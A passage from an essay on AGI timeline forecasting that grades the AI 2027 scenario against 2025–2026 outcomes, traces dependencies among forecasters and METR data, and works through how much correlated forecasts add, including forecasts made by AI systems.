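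Metaculus users have also erred in the other direction. When 81 of them predicted what date top forecasters would give in July 2022, their forecast was about five years too late. These cases are too few to show whether Metaculus users tend to predict AGI too early or too late.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65%, but the components varied a lot:

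| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The published 65% gives each category of prediction its own weight. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the time horizon, the pace of progress was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace in the published curve, which contained an error.

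The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI take over research during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, AI would take over research roughly 32 to 51 months after publication, between December 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August their estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in what they graded. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which was among the scenario's worst. They also acknowledge some qualitative misses, such as the prediction that China would be merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

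A forecast has not necessarily failed if events move at less than 100% of its pace. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as the most likely year in *AI 2027*, but their medians were later, which implied that events would run somewhat behind the scenario. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

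How much AI speeds up software research matters most to the authors' dates and is also the hardest quantity to grade. In February they judged that the speedup was smaller than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

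Readers can't check most of the evidence for that reversal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the revenue and benchmark grades, so those deserve more trust.

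### Who relies on whom

The dates from Metaculus and the modellers have converged since 2023. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the forecasters had worked separately, because Metaculus users can read the modellers' forecasts and both groups follow the same news.

Some of the connections are closer than that:

- Lifland builds the AI Futures Model and also has a record as a forecaster. Longterm Wiki's *Eli Lifland* describes him as top-ranked. Anyone who counts "good forecasters" and "modellers" as separate witnesses may count him twice.
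- Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt.
- Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR, whose measurements the AI Futures Model uses.
- Alexander, whose blog published the retrospective on Cotra's model, is one of the authors of *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander rewrote several drafts of it.
- Todd used the AI Futures Project's own grading in his comparison of forecasters.

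Several of these forecasts use METR's work. The AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Greenblatt's 2025 update relied on the same trend, so the trend can influence Kokotajlo's forecast both directly and through Greenblatt's opinion. LEAP asked its panel to forecast the trend. In November, METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues. If METR has overestimated how quickly AI is improving, several apparently separate forecasts are too early for the same reason.

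The shared date may still be right. Good evidence should lead people to agree, and METR may be right. But a reader who has already taken METR's results into account shouldn't become much more confident on hearing that four other people found them convincing.

### How much a second forecast adds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, and then hears a forecaster say that it will. On similar questions, the forecaster says yes 75% of the time when the answer turns out to be yes, and 25% of the time when it turns out to be no. The reader should now put the chance at 75%.

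A second forecaster with the same record also says yes. If this forecaster worked independently, the reader's probability should rise from 75% to 90%. But suppose the second forecaster repeats the first one's answer nine times in ten and works it out independently only one time in ten. The second forecaster then says yes 97.5% of the time if AGI is coming by 2035 and 92.5% of the time if it isn't. Because these rates are so close, the second yes raises the probability only from 75% to 76%.

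A disagreement would be much more informative. If the second forecaster says no, the reader knows the answer wasn't copied, and the probability falls back to 50%. For the same reason, superforecasters who have seen the same releases as everyone else and still give a much later date deserve consideration, even from readers who think they are wrong.

Larger crowds don't solve the problem. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by *s* years, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is:

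error = s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

With a typical individual error of ten years, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Two forecasts | Ten forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 years | 3.2 years | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 years | 7.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.9 | 9.7 years | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |

At a correlation of 0.9, adding a second forecast cuts the error by about three months, and adding any number of forecasts would cut it by only about six. Nobody knows the correlation between AGI forecasts, because no AGI question has resolved. The XPT's four AI results suggest that it is high, at least among people who forecast at the same time, since both groups missed in the same direction on all four.

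### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems are now another possible source of AGI dates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as mostly ordinary frontier models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. Alexander asked one how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on the wording.

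AI forecasting systems only recently caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. As late as May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters led individual bots in its comparisons.

On AGI, AI forecasters may be most useful for answering more conditional questions than any human panel would. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether governments slow development or whether China blockades Taiwan, have 1,024 possible combinations, and an AI could give an AGI date for each with some extra computation. Readers could then see how much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and Metaculus's comes from the project's assumption that nobody slows development.

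However, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts who spoke to Alexander think the systems have improved but are still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

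Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he consulted don't think there is a problem. An AI forecaster also can't practise on resolved AGI questions, because there aren't any. It would search the same web as everyone else, so if asked for an AGI date, it would probably find the Metaculus median and the AI Futures Project's posts within minutes. An answer close to theirs would add about as much information as the second forecaster who copies nine times in ten.
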